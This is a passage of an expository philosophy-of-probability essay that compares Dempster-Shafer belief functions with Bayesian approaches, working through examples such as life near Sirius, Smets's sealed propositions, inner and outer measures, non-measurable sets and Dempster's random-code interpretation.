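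If the coin's chance of heads is distributed evenly from 0 to 1, the probability of heads on the first toss is the average chance, 1/2. The probability of two heads is the average of the squared chance, 1/3. So after one head, the probability of another is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. But if the coin has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, one more head raises the probability of heads only from 1/2 to 52/103, or about 0.505. Philosophers call this stability under new evidence "resilience".

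I think this reply defeats Popper's argument, because step 3 is false. The million tosses do not change the probability of heads on a single toss, but they greatly change the probabilities of runs of heads and how much the next result should change anyone's opinion. A frame that contains only heads and tails for a single toss cannot represent this difference, but a Bayesian can always use a larger frame.

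The critics can still object to the distribution over chances. An even distribution implies 90% confidence that the chance of heads is below 0.9, and someone who has never seen the coin has no evidence for that. *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference* (2014) argues more generally that any Bayesian prior (the distribution held before seeing the data) fixes the relative importance of every two possible values, so none can represent total ignorance. Shafer (1982), in *Lindley’s Paradox*, complains that Bayesian analysis seems to treat a widely spread prior as strong prior evidence. The Bayesian therefore needs a reason to spread the probability evenly over chances rather than, say, over their squares.

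### Life near Sirius

Shafer's 1976 book has an example in which scientists wonder whether there is life around the star Sirius and have no evidence either way. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* works through it. The scientists could list two answers, "life" and "no life". They could also list three: "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets". The argument against equal division has three premises:

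1. On either list, the scientists have no evidence that favours one answer over another.
2. If so, they should give every answer on the list the same probability.
3. The probability of life should not depend on which list they write down, because "there is life" is the same proposition on both.

The first two premises give life a probability of 1/2 on the short list and 1/3 on the long one, which contradicts the third.

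| State of opinion | Life | No life |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division, two answers | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equal division, three answers | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Vacuous belief function, either list | Bel = 0, Pl = 1 | Bel = 0, Pl = 1 |

The vacuous function gives the same numbers on both lists because it remains vacuous on a finer frame. Each focal set becomes the set of all the finer answers it covers and keeps its mass, so the mass of 1 on the whole old frame moves to the whole new one.

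If we carry the probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 over in the same way, "life" still gets 1/2, and the other 1/2 goes to the pair "planets but no life" and "no planets". The result is a belief function but no longer a precise probability. A Bayesian has to divide the second 1/2 between the two members of the pair. Giving 1/4 to each keeps "life" at 1/2, but then the three answers are no longer equally probable.

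The starting probability also affects later conclusions. In an example from Smets, a witness with a reliability of 0.7 testifies that a killer is male. If "male" starts at 1/2, its probability becomes 0.7 plus half of the remaining 0.3, or 0.85. A starting value of 1/3 would give 0.8. The belief function gives "male" a belief of 0.7, all of it from the testimony.

Bayesians can reply that the choice of list already contains information. The philosopher Jon Williamson defends equal division by arguing that a choice of language encodes some of our evidence.

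This reply works surprisingly well for Sirius. The long list has no entry for life without planets. If we combine the two yes-or-no questions, about life and about planets, we get four answers with probability 1/4 each, and life has probability 1/2. Learning that life requires planets rules out life without planets, and conditioning raises each of the other three answers to 1/3. A Bayesian would therefore expect someone who learned this to lower the probability of life from 1/2 to 1/3.

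Other examples contain no such hidden fact. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, considers a marble of unknown colour. Dividing probability equally between "green" and "not green" gives green 1/2, but dividing it equally among "green", "red" and "neither" gives green 1/3. Splitting "not green" into "red" and "neither" requires no new information about the marble. The bent coin has the same problem if it might land on its edge. Seidenfeld notes that comparing each of the three outcomes with its negation gives each a probability of 1/2, and these sum to 3/2.

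Wilcox defends the principle of indifference only where there is a "uniquely correct partition" of the possibilities, and grants that in some cases there arguably isn't one. Such a partition is hard to find in an example by the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and we have to say how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Norton thinks it far-fetched that some special feature of one partition would justify dividing probability equally over that partition alone. Even if there were such a feature, the paradox would return for anyone who didn't know about it.

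Norton also gives the example of a glass that holds a mixture of water and wine, where the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2. An even distribution over the first ratio gives "more water than wine" a probability of 2/3, because the stretch from 1 to 2 is two thirds of the range. By the same calculation, an even distribution over the second ratio gives "more wine than water" a probability of 2/3. Both can't be right, and neither description can contain information that the other lacks, because swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns one into the other. Climate scientists have a similar choice between describing how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls, since the two are inversely related.

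A Bayesian can avoid this particular difficulty by spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, which gives 1/2 to each side. Norton accepts that some distributions respect the symmetry between water and wine, but proves that the solution doesn't generalise. If we know only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, we can redescribe it in so many equally good ways that no distribution respects them all.

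These examples show that equal division can't be a general rule for turning ignorance into probabilities, but they don't refute Bayesians who never accepted the rule. Followers of Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey reject the second premise and allow any coherent probabilities that fit the evidence, so they could give life near Sirius a probability of 0.4 on both lists. But nothing in the evidence favours 0.4 over 0.3, and the critics originally objected to having to choose such a number. Still, one can reject precise probabilities without accepting belief functions. Seidenfeld welcomes Shafer's zeros for heads and tails but would rather read them as the lower bounds of a set of probabilities.

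### Three sealed propositions

Smets argues more directly that the degree of belief should be 0. In his example, somebody has written a proposition on each of three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C. You know that exactly one is true, but not what any of them is about.

1. Nothing distinguishes the sheets, so Bel(A) = Bel(B) = Bel(C) = α.
2. You have no more reason to believe "A or B" than to believe C, and no less, so Bel(A ∪ B) = α.
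3. A and B cannot both be true, so Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) = 2α.

Therefore 2α ≤ α, and since α can't be negative, it must be 0. The same reasoning applies to "A or C" and "B or C". Every proposition except the whole frame then has belief 0, so the belief function must be the vacuous one. A precise probability would have to give each sheet 1/3 and "A or B" 2/3, which violates step 2.

Step 3 holds for every belief function, but it does not follow from ignorance alone. Norton also gives the same degree of belief to every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible, but requires only that no proposition get a lower degree than one that implies it. A value of 1/2 for all six such propositions would satisfy that requirement, and so would 0. Smets gets 0 because belief functions are superadditive.

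Bayesians will object to step 2. By step 1, A and C deserve equal belief. But "A or B" is true whenever A is true, and also when B is. So if B is a real possibility, they would say, "A or B" deserves more belief than A, and therefore more than C.

Smets simply asserts that there is no reason to prefer either. Norton gives two arguments that would support this premise. One is that ignorance should stay the same when the possibilities are regrouped. In an example from Keynes, you don't know whether a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and you could just as well treat the last two as one possibility, "the British Isles". Similarly, whoever prepared the sheets might have put "A or B" on a single sheet.

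The other argument concerns negation. Suppose you are about to receive a coded message about "land" and "sea", and there are two code books in which the same number means "sea" in one and "not sea" in the other. Norton argues that if you are completely ignorant, finding out that the other book is in use shouldn't change your degree of belief in what that number means, so you must believe "sea" and "not sea" equally. Since "A or B" is the negation of C, the same principle would give step 2.

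But you know that C is on one sheet and its negation covers two, which seems to break the symmetry. Norton replies to this kind of objection that exchanging propositions with their negations still only relabels the same set of propositions. A Bayesian will answer that the number of sheets is the only information you have, and that you ought to use it.

I think the disagreement is about what α measures. If it measures how strongly you should expect a proposition to be true, the Bayesian objection seems right to me. If it measures support from evidence, the mere possibility of B adds nothing to the support for "A or B", and step 2 is true. But then the argument is hardly needed, because without evidence none of these propositions has any support. Smith skips the argument and assigns a mass of 1 to the whole frame when there is no evidence. Smets's argument shows that this view is consistent,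 but it probably won't persuade anyone who thinks of belief as expectation.

### A thousand alternatives

The Bayesian objection is harder to dismiss when there are a thousand sheets instead of three. Exactly one proposition is true, and there is no evidence about which. The vacuous function gives a belief of 0 to "number 17 is true", which sounds reasonable, but also to "number 17 is not true", which holds in 999 of the thousand alternatives. If we build up a proposition by adding one alternative at a time, the belief in it stays at 0 until it includes all thousand, and then jumps to 1.

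Wilcox makes the point with two urns. Every ball in the first is black or white, while a ball in the second could be any of ten colours, and you know nothing about the proportions in either. Wilcox thinks you should be less confident of drawing black from the second urn. If drawing black won you a million dollars, you would presumably choose the first. Wilcox is arguing against representing ignorance by a set of probabilities covering every value from 0 to 1, but the vacuous function has the same difficulty, since it gives black a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 for either urn.

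A defender of belief functions will answer that a belief of 0 means lack of support, not disbelief. Disbelieving "not number 17" would mean believing that number 17 is true, and the vacuous function assigns a belief of 0 to that as well. The plausibility of "not number 17" is 1, so the proposition remains completely open.

This corrects a misreading of the 0, but "Number 17" also has a plausibility of 1. The two propositions have the same belief and the same plausibility, so neither number can justify being more confident in one than in the other.

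The defender might say that the extra confidence comes from evidence we have assumed without saying so. People who imagine a thousand alternatives may well think of a lottery. If they know the draw is fair, each ticket has mass 1/1,000 and "not number 17" has belief 0.999. Wilcox tries to exclude this by stipulating that you know nothing about the proportions in the urns or the habits of whoever filled them. The intuition seems to remain, although Wilcox accepts that some people don't share it.

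A better defence starts from the choice of list. Number 17 might itself cover 999 more specific possibilities, and equal division over the longer list would then give it 999 shares out of 1,998, or 1/2. The figure of 0.999 for "not number 17" is right only if the original thousand alternatives should count equally, which is why Wilcox needs a uniquely correct partition. The defender can say that anyone who knows they should count equally already has evidence, so isn't totally ignorant and shouldn't use the vacuous function.

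That position is consistent but demanding. It implies that someone who has no evidence, and sees no reason to treat the thousand alternatives as on a par, should be no more confident in "not number 17" than in "number 17". I find this acceptable for degrees of support but not for degrees of confidence, which people need when they have to choose between bets. Splitting the mass equally for betting would give "not number 17" a probability of 0.999, as expected, but the result would again depend on how the alternatives are listed.

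## Propositions outside the reach of a probability measure

Equal division gives every proposition a probability, but probability theory doesn't require this. Whoever builds a probability model chooses which events it covers, and the model of the fair die left out where on the table the die stops. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern started from this freedom in *Uncertainty, Belief, and Probability* (1991). The probabilities in a model determine a lower and an upper value for every event outside it, and Fagin and Halpern showed that the lower values satisfy all the inequalities for belief.

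### Measuring an event from inside and outside

A probability measure μ is defined on a family of subsets of the frame, called the measurable events. The family must contain the whole frame, the complement of each member, and the union of any two members. On infinite frames, the usual definition also requires the union of any countable collection of members. μ obeys the ordinary probability axioms on this family and assigns no value to any other subset.

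Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The measurable events are the empty set, {red}, {blue, yellow} and the whole frame, with probabilities 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. "Red or yellow" is not one of them, but the measure still restricts it from both sides:

inner(A) = the largest μ(B) over all measurable B ⊆ A

outer(A) = the smallest μ(B) over all measurable B ⊇ A

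The event {red, yellow} has an inner measure of 0.3, the probability of {red}, which is the most probable measurable event inside it. Its outer measure is 1 because the only measurable event that contains it is the whole frame.

| Proposition | μ | Inner measure | Outer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| {red} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {blue} | none | 0 | 0.7 |
| {yellow} | none | 0 | 0.7 |
| {red, blue} | none | 0.3 | 1 |
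| {red, yellow} | none | 0.3 | 1 |
| {blue, yellow} | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On a finite frame, one can find the largest value without a search by taking the union of all the measurable events inside A, as *On Some Equivalence Relations between Incidence Calculus and Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (2013) points out. This union is itself measurable, and its probability is the inner measure of A. On an infinite frame there may be no largest or smallest value, so the definitions use the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound instead.

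### Why every inner measure is a belief function

On a finite frame, we can find the masses directly. We define the block of an answer x as the intersection of all the measurable events that contain x. Intersections of measurable events are measurable, so the block is the smallest measurable event containing x. The urn has two blocks, {red} and {blue, yellow}.

Different blocks never overlap. If z lies in the block of x, then the block of z is part of the block of x. The block of z must also contain x, because otherwise removing it from the block of x would leave a smaller measurable event that still contained x, which is impossible. The two blocks are therefore the same. So if two blocks share an answer, both equal that answer's block and are identical.

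Every measurable event is a union of blocks, because it contains the whole block of each of its answers. The probabilities of the blocks are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a mass function whose focal sets are the blocks with positive probability. The largest measurable event inside A is the union of the blocks inside A, so its probability is the sum of their masses, which is Bel(A). Similarly, the outer measure of A is the total mass of the blocks that overlap A, which is Pl(A).

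An inner measure is an ordinary probability for the coarser question of which block contains the true answer. If only the empty set and the whole frame are measurable, the frame is the only block, and the inner measure is the vacuous belief function.

### Overlapping focal sets need a finer frame

Many belief functions have overlapping focal sets, so they can't be inner measures on their own frame. Take the frame {a, b, c} with m({a, b}) = m({b, c}) = 1/2. Suppose this belief function were the inner measure of some probability measure. Since {b, c} has belief 1/2, while {b} and {c} each have belief 0, {b, c} would have to be measurable with probability 1/2. Its complement {a} would then also have probability 1/2, but the belief in {a} is 0.

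A finer frame removes the contradiction. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, picks a or b if it lands heads, and picks b or c if it lands tails. Nobody knows how they choose within each pair. The finer frame has four answers: "a after heads", "b after heads", "b after tails" and "c after tails". The first two form a block with probability 1/2, and so do the last two. The old proposition "a or b" contains the whole heads block but only part of the tails block, so its inner measure is 1/2. The old proposition "b" contains one answer from each block, so its inner measure is 0 and its outer measure is 1. These numbers agree with the original belief function.

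The construction works for any mass function on a finite frame. We replace each answer x with the pairs (x, F), one for every focal set F that contains x, and group the pairs with the same F into a block with probability m(F). Answers that belong to no focal set go into an extra block with probability 0. In the new frame, A becomes the set of all elements that came from answers in A. The block for F lies inside this set exactly when F ⊆ A, so the set's inner measure equals Bel(A). The new frame has twelve answers for the earlier example, in which all seven non-empty subsets of {a, b, c} were focal sets.

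Fagin and Halpern claimed that belief functions and inner measures are exactly the same on formulas, meaning sentences such as "the answer is a or b". *Belief functions and inner measures* (Voorbraak, 1992) shows that on sets, the inner measures are only a proper subclass of the belief functions on a frame. Representing the other belief functions as inner measures requires refining the frame, and Voorbraak argues that the use of formulas obscured this. A model may contain several states in which the same formulas are true. If the language has no word for the coin, "b after heads" and "b after tails" are two such states, so the model already contains the finer frame implicitly.

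The theorem about formulas still holds after the correction, but the correction matters for ordinary evidence. The focal sets for the bank witness, {Tony, Dick} and the whole frame, overlap, so gaps in a measure on the three suspects can't account for them. We also need to include the question of whether the testimony is reliable, with a probability of 0.6 for "yes". The equivalence will not reassure someone who doubts that the testimony's reliability has a precise probability.

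### Good's comparisons

The statistician I. J. Good had already connected subjective probability with inner and outer measures. His essay *Symposium on current views of subjective probability* (Good, 1966), which first appeared in 1962, describes subjective probability as "the measure of a non-measurable set". People often judge that one proposition is more probable than another, but seldom that a proposition has some exact probability. Together with the axioms, these comparisons give each proposition a lower and an upper value, which behave similarly to inner and outer measures.

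However, the lowest probabilities consistent with a person's judgments do not always form an inner measure. Suppose someone judges only that none of the three answers a, b and c is more probable than its negation. Each answer then has a probability of at most 1/2, so each pair has at least 1/2, while any single answer may have 0. These lowest values are those of the capacity v, which failed the three-proposition inequality. Every inner measure is totally monotone, so none can produce these values, even on a finer frame.

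Voorbraak later developed a "partial probability theory" that represents opinion by constraints on probability measures, without assuming that the constraints determine a unique measure. Childers and Majer, in *Eliciting Uncertainties*, stay closer to measure theory. They distinguish a person's judgements from how the person expresses them, and define probability-like functions on incomplete families of propositions. Partial inner and outer measures represent approximate reports of what the person thinks.

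### Sets that cannot have a symmetric probability

On a finite frame, one can always fill the gaps mathematically by dividing each block's probability among its members. "Yellow" could get any probability from 0 to 0.7, such as 0.35. Some infinite frames have gaps that are harder to fill.

Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, consider a device at the centre of a hollow sphere that emits a particle in a random direction. If the device is fair, any region of the sphere should have the same probability as any rotation of that region. But a theorem proved by Robinson in 1947 divides the surface into four sets A, B, C and D such that B is a rotation of B ∪ C ∪ D, and C is a rotation of A ∪ B ∪ C. If all four had probabilities:

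1. P(B) = P(B) + P(C) + P(D), so C and D would have probability 0.
2. P(C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C), so A and B would have probability 0.
3. The whole surface would then have probability 0 instead of 1.

The impossibility of giving every set a probability depends on requiring symmetry. Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, explains how to give every set a probability by choosing one point and assigning 1 to every set that contains it and 0 to the rest. This assignment satisfies the probability axioms but makes the device as unfair as possible.

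The existence of such sets also depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, argues that a rational person may assign no probabilities to these sets. Real instruments locate a pointer only within some interval. Even an infinitely precise reading would not tell us whether the pointer had landed in a set that nobody can specify except by appeal to arbitrary selections.

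Li's defence does not cover gaps like the one for "yellow", a proposition anyone can check by looking at the ball. Li also gives an example in which leaving out an ordinary proposition is a mistake. A lamp lights when a spinner stops in the first eighth of a circle, but an investigator considers only events made up of whole quarters. The best available hypothesis is that the lamp lights when the spinner stops in the first quarter, and half of the stops in that quarter will contradict it.

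### No probability, or an unknown one

For the urn, it is natural to say that yellow has an unknown probability. If k of the 100 balls are yellow, the chance of drawing a yellow ball is k/100, where k is between 0 and 70. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, describe the general case, in which someone chooses a block with a known probability and then a member of that block with an unknown probability. Belief and plausibility are then the best available lower and upper bounds on the probability of any event.

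A proposition with no assigned probability may not always have an unknown one. Fagin and Halpern discuss three prisoners, a, b and c, one of whom will be pardoned, each with probability 1/3. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will be executed. The jailer must say "c" if b is pardoned and "b" if c is pardoned, but can say either if a is pardoned. "The jailer says b" therefore has an inner measure of 1/3 and an outer measure of 2/3. They suppose that, when free to choose, the jailer says "b" with some unknown probability α, which makes the total probability (1 + α)/3. But if the jailer has never faced this choice and will decide on a whim, α may have no true value.

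Dorr (2024), in *Does Non-Measurability Favour Imprecision?*, cites a proof by Enrique Ruspini that the inner and outer measures of a proposition A are the lowest and highest values A can get when one extends the measure coherently to cover it. On a finite frame, one gets the lowest value by assigning each block's probability to a member outside A whenever the block has one. Only the blocks entirely inside A then contribute to A's probability, and their total is the inner measure.

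The two answers give the pair (0.3, 1) for "red or yellow" different meanings. If "red or yellow" has an unknown probability, 0.3 is a lower bound on it and probably too low, and counting the balls would reveal the true figure. A Bayesian can also put a distribution over the possible values of k and average over them to get a single probability. If "red or yellow" has no probability, 0.3 is the exact probability of "red", which implies "red or yellow". It doesn't underestimate anything, and there are no candidate values to average.

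For sets like those on the sphere, assuming that an unknown symmetric probability exists leads to a contradiction. Every coherent extension to all the sets breaks the symmetry, so anyone who knows that the device is fair knows that each of these extensions is wrong. Isaacs, Hajek and Hawthorne (2022), in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, conclude that an imprecise probability is much better here than the alternative, which is no probability at all. They use the inner and outer measures as its endpoints. These endpoints preserve differences between sets that would be lost if the sets were simply left without probabilities. Thong notes, for example, that one unmeasurable set may have the pair (0.25, 0.75) and another (0, 0.0001). Thong also quotes Isaacs, Hajek and Hawthorne as insisting that such credences are "nothing like sets of precise probabilities".

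Dorr's objection to their view concerns learning. A fair coin decides which of two spinners you receive. The lamp on the boring spinner lights for one third of the circle. The lamp on the interesting one lights for an unmeasurable set with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. In thirty spins, the lamp lights ten times, the most likely number for the boring spinner. Dorr thinks you should obviously become more confident that you have the boring one.

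The pair (0, 1) gives a different result. The boring spinner produces that exact record of thirty spins with probability (1/3)¹⁰ × (2/3)²⁰, or about five in a billion. For the interesting spinner, the same record has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1. Updating therefore reduces the lower value for "boring" from 1/2 to about five in a billion.

Suppose instead that the interesting lamp has an unknown chance c of lighting, the same on every spin, and that the spins are independent. The probability of the record is then c¹⁰ × (1 − c)²⁰, which is highest when c = 1/3, where it equals the figure for the boring spinner. The probability of "boring" therefore can't fall below 1/2, whatever c is. So a pair that means the same on either answer for a single spin can lead to opposite conclusions after thirty. The difference comes from assuming one stable chance, which someone who denies that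 the lamp has a chance isn't entitled to do.

Goodsell and Nebel accept an additivity principle for "equally likely": if X and Y are equally likely, and Z is incompatible with both, then "X or Z" and "Y or Z" are equally likely. They show that this principle conflicts with symmetry on the sphere, and give up symmetry. But if propositions with the same pair of belief and plausibility values count as equally likely, the principle fails even for the vacuous function on three suspects. "Tony" and "Tony or Dick" both have the pair (0, 1). Adding Smith to the first gives "Tony or Smith", which still has (0, 1), but adding Smith to the second gives the whole frame, which is certain and has (1, 1).

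Two propositions can therefore have equal pairs without being equally likely. Someone who thinks the probabilities are unknown can avoid confusing the two by comparing propositions under every candidate probability, and "Tony or Dick" is never less probable than "Tony" under any of them. Goodsell and Nebel similarly suggest that people who prefer to bet on red in Ellsberg's urn need not think red is more likely than another colour. They may not know which is more likely, and prefer a bet whose probability they know.

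Dorr has two further objections to using inner and outer measures to define a person's lower and upper degrees of belief. First, anyone who has a degree of belief in one necessary truth and one impossibility would have a lower and an upper degree of belief in every proposition, including those they have never considered. Second, if a person's precise degrees of belief take only finitely many values, their lower and upper degrees can take only those values.

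In the urn, this second restriction leaves only the values 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. If you saw ten yellow balls go in, the lower value for yellow should be 0.1, with masses of 0.3 on {red}, 0.1 on {yellow} and 0.6 on {blue, yellow}. Two of these focal sets overlap, so no measure on the three colours gives the right result. A measure would give it on a finer frame that distinguishes the ten yellow balls you saw from the other sixty blue or yellow ones.

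## Belief as the probability that the evidence implies a proposition

An inner measure can represent the bank witness's testimony only if the frame also includes whether she is reliable. Dempster's construction keeps her reliability separate from the question of interest. It starts from a question whose answers have known probabilities, and each answer limits the question of interest to a set of possibilities.

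### From one question to another

Let S be the set of answers to the question with known probabilities. For each s in S, let Γ(s) be the set of answers in the frame that remain possible if s is correct. Γ is a multivalued mapping, because it can connect one s with several answers in the frame. If Γ(s) is never empty, then:

- m(A) = the probability that Γ(s) = A
- Bel(A) = the probability that Γ(s) ⊆ A
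- Pl(A) = the probability that Γ(s) overlaps A

Bel(A) is therefore the probability that the correct s implies A. Mathematicians also call Γ a random set, because it maps a random s to a set, as an ordinary random variable maps it to a number. If every Γ(s) contains a single answer, Bel is a precise probability. If Γ(s) is empty for some s, that s cannot be correct, so we remove it and divide the remaining probabilities by their total.

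In Smets's example, a murder witness says that the killer is male, and we know the probability that the witness is reliable.

| Is the witness reliable? | Probability | What the testimony leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | male |
| No | 0.3 | male or female |

The testimony implies "male" only if the witness is reliable, so "male" has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1. It doesn't imply "female" whether or not the witness is reliable, so "female" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3. The Bayesian with an even prior, who gave "male" a probability of 0.85, gives "female" the other 0.15.

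Smets divides the 0.85 into a "justified" component of 0.7 and a "random" component of 0.15. In his view, the random component would matter only if a random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male.

### Where the missing 0.3 belongs

The missing 0.3 does not belong to "female", because an unreliable witness can still be right by chance. For example, the witness may have seen a man other than the killer and said "male" when the killer was also male. Giving the 0.3 to "female" would be correct if an unreliable witness always said the opposite of the truth. Smets includes lying among the ways the witness might be unreliable, which fits the model only if the liar doesn't know the killer's sex or doesn't care about it.

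A lie can leave a question open even when the liar knows the truth. *Constructive Probability* (Shafer, 1981) takes an example from Lambert about a device that tells the truth with chance s and otherwise lies. Suppose the device reports that the butler did it, and the butler is a man. If the report is true, the killer is male. If it is a lie, the killer is someone else, who could be a man or a woman. With s = 0.7, "not the butler" gets a belief of 0.3, but "female" gets 0.

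In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, Dempster (2007) gives every proposition three probabilities that sum to 1: one for it, one against it and one of "don't know". "Male" gets (0.7, 0, 0.3) and "female" gets (0, 0.7, 0.3). Dempster denies that this implies a true probability of "male" between 0.7 and 1, because the theory contains no true probabilities.

He also argues that "don't know" is implicit in every Bayesian analysis. Anyone who builds a model leaves out countless questions, such as the killer's height, and so assumes that nothing relevant is known about them. That is true, but it shows ignorance only about questions outside the model, so a Bayesian can agree and still want a probability for the killer's sex, which is inside it.

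Bayesians argue more convincingly that even if the witness is unreliable, what we believed about the killer's sex before the testimony should still count. Suppose police records show that nine killers in ten are men. The probability of "male" is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and a detective who ignored the records would waste time on unlikely suspects. Smets sets such information aside, pointing out that courts may not use it. But a rule about what can count against a defendant doesn't show that the records aren't evidence.

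A defender of belief functions can accept the records as further evidence. The two sides then disagree only about cases without such records, where the 0.15 for "female" comes entirely from dividing 0.3 equally between two answers. In those cases, 0 is the correct measure of support for "female", and using 0.15 as a measure of expectation is only as justified as the equal division.

### Messages in random codes

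Reviewers of Shafer's 1976 book asked what a degree of belief of 0.7 means and how anyone could tell whether theirs was 0.7 or 0.6. The murder witness example suggests an answer for simple support functions, and Shafer extends it to all belief functions with a story about codes.

Someone draws a code at random from a list, uses it to encode a message, and sends us the result. We know the list and the chance of each code, but not which one the sender drew. We try every code in turn, and each produces a message of the form "the truth is in A". For the bank robbery, the results might be:

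| Code | Chance | Decoded message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Tony or Dick |
| 2 | 0.2 | Dick |
| 3 | 0.3 | Tony, Dick or Smith |

If the true message is infallible and we have no other evidence, our belief in a proposition should be the chance that the true message implies it. That gives a belief of 0.7 for "Tony or Dick" and 0.2 for "Dick". For Smith, belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.3. We can produce any belief function on a finite frame by changing the chances and messages.

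Shafer uses these stories as a scale for judging real evidence, which rarely consists of a coded message or of known chances by which the truth came about. A Bayesian who gives "male" a probability of 0.7 judges the evidence to be as strong as knowing that a chance process produces a male killer 70% of the time. Someone who gives it a belief of 0.7 instead compares the evidence to a message that has a 0.7 chance of meaning "male" and otherwise means nothing. Shafer thinks the second comparison will often be easier, because people can often assess how reliable a source is even when they have no idea how the truth came about, but he doesn't claim that either comparison will always work.

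A Bayesian will question Shafer's assumption that code 2 still has a chance of 0.2 after we see the encoded text. A Bayesian would multiply each code's chance by the prior probability that the sender wanted to send the message it yields. If "Dick" was four times as likely a message as either of the others, the chances 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 would become proportional to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and the probability of code 2 would rise to 0.5. The original chances would stay the same only if the three messages were equally likely in advance.

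Shafer concedes in a footnote that one could refuse to keep the chances and treat the true message as an unknown quantity in a statistical model. He replies that such a model wouldn't be very useful without other evidence about the message. That seems fair if we know nothing about the sender, but it means that keeping the chances is a judgement about the case and doesn't follow from the story.

### Provable or true

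In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl (1990) describes the same quantity in terms of logic. Suppose there are several sets of axioms, each with a probability of being the set that the evidence establishes. Bel(A) is the total probability of the sets from which A follows. Pearl calls it the "probability of provability", where "provable" means only that A is true in every case the axioms allow. For the murder witness, "the killer is male" is an axiom with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 no axiom concerns the killer's sex.

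On this reading, beliefs are not additive because the evidence may prove neither A nor ¬A. The event "A is provable" has an ordinary, precise probability, so anyone who objects to precise probabilities for propositions has to explain why the axioms should have them.

Pearl thinks this reading also exposes a weakness, which I. J. Good and Isaac Levi had already criticised. He asks why we should care how likely the evidence is to prove A, when what we usually want to know is how likely A itself is. An engineer diagnosing a circuit wants to know the probability that a component is faulty, not the probability that the evidence leaves no other explanation. Suppose one of two equally suspect components has failed, and a test with a reliability of 0.1 points to the first. The belief that the first is faulty is 0.1, but a Bayesian gives it a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. An engineer who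 replaced only components with a belief above 1/2 would leave the first in place even though it was probably faulty.

In other cases, we do want the probability of necessity. Construction planners may ask how probable it is that shortages will force them to change the design. But the shortages might also make every design impossible, and it would be wrong to remove those contradictory cases, although one can remove them when decoding messages from a consistent sender. Pearl found that only one kind of question fits the whole theory, a question about the past such as how probable it is, given that the builders finished, that they had to change the design. A criminal trial seems similar, since the prosecution has to establish guilt, not merely make it probable.

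Bjorndahl (2025), in *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*, calculates both quantities in a single model. A friend looks at a fair coin that you cannot see, and says "Heads". You had thought it 60% likely that the friend would report accurately, 20% likely that the friend would say "Heads" whatever happened, and 20% likely that the friend would say "Tails" whatever happened. After the report, three possibilities remain:

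| Friend | Coin | Probability after the report | Does the report imply heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Heads | 3/5 | Yes |
| Always says "Heads" | Heads | 1/5 | No |
| Always says "Heads" | Tails | 1/5 | No |

Given the friend's report, the probability of heads is 4/5, but the probability that the report implies heads is only 3/5. The difference is the probability that the coin landed heads but the friend would have said heads however it landed. Bjorndahl proves that the probability that the evidence implies a proposition is always a belief function and never exceeds the proposition's ordinary conditional probability.

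If you were certain from the start that your friend was accurate, your probability for that is still 1 after the friend reports "Heads". Bjorndahl's belief function gives that proposition 0, because no interpretation of "Heads" implies that the friend is accurate. The function measures what the report supports and leaves out what you assumed in order to interpret it. Dempster's mapping, by contrast, starts from a probability of 0.7 that the witness is reliable, so on a frame that includes the witness's reliability, "the witness is reliable" gets a belief of 0.7.

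In Bjorndahl's model, the report can also change the probability that the friend is accurate. Suppose the friend is accurate with probability 0.6 and otherwise always says "Heads". Hearing "Heads" then lowers the probability of accuracy to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which is also the new belief in heads. Keeping 0.6 would overstate the support for heads. The calculation requires a prior for the coin as well as for the friend, so it shows Bayesians how to measure support but doesn't help anyone who lacks a prior.

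Support for a proposition can mean the certainty of the evidence in its favour, or the belief in it once all the evidence is combined. Özgün and Pinto Prieto, in *A Qualitative Logic for Uncertain Evidence and Belief Comparison*, give the example of a health institution that has studies of certainty 0.8 in favour of one group of foods, 0.83 against it, and 0.6 in favour of another group. Every study supporting the first group is more certain than any supporting the second, but once all the evidence is combined, belief in the second is about 0.6 and belief in the first only about 0.2, because of the strong evidence against the first. Their logic has separate symbols for the two comparisons, and Bel represents only the one that takes the opposing evidence into account.

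### A chance with no prior probability

Dempster originally set out to extend Fisher's fiducial argument, a way of drawing inferences without a prior, from continuous measurements to counts. Suppose a scale has random errors with a known bell-shaped distribution centred on 0, and it shows 50 grams. Fisher kept using that distribution for the error after seeing the reading. The true weight is 50 minus the error, so it gets a bell-shaped distribution centred on 50. This is an ordinary probability distribution because each possible error leaves exactly one possible weight.

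Counts are less informative because each possible random input leaves a range of values. Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Generated by a Random Closed Interval* uses the example of an unknown chance of success, θ. Suppose ten independent trials produce seven successes.

1. Imagine that each trial draws a number evenly from 0 to 1 and succeeds if the number is at most θ. Every trial then has a chance θ of success.
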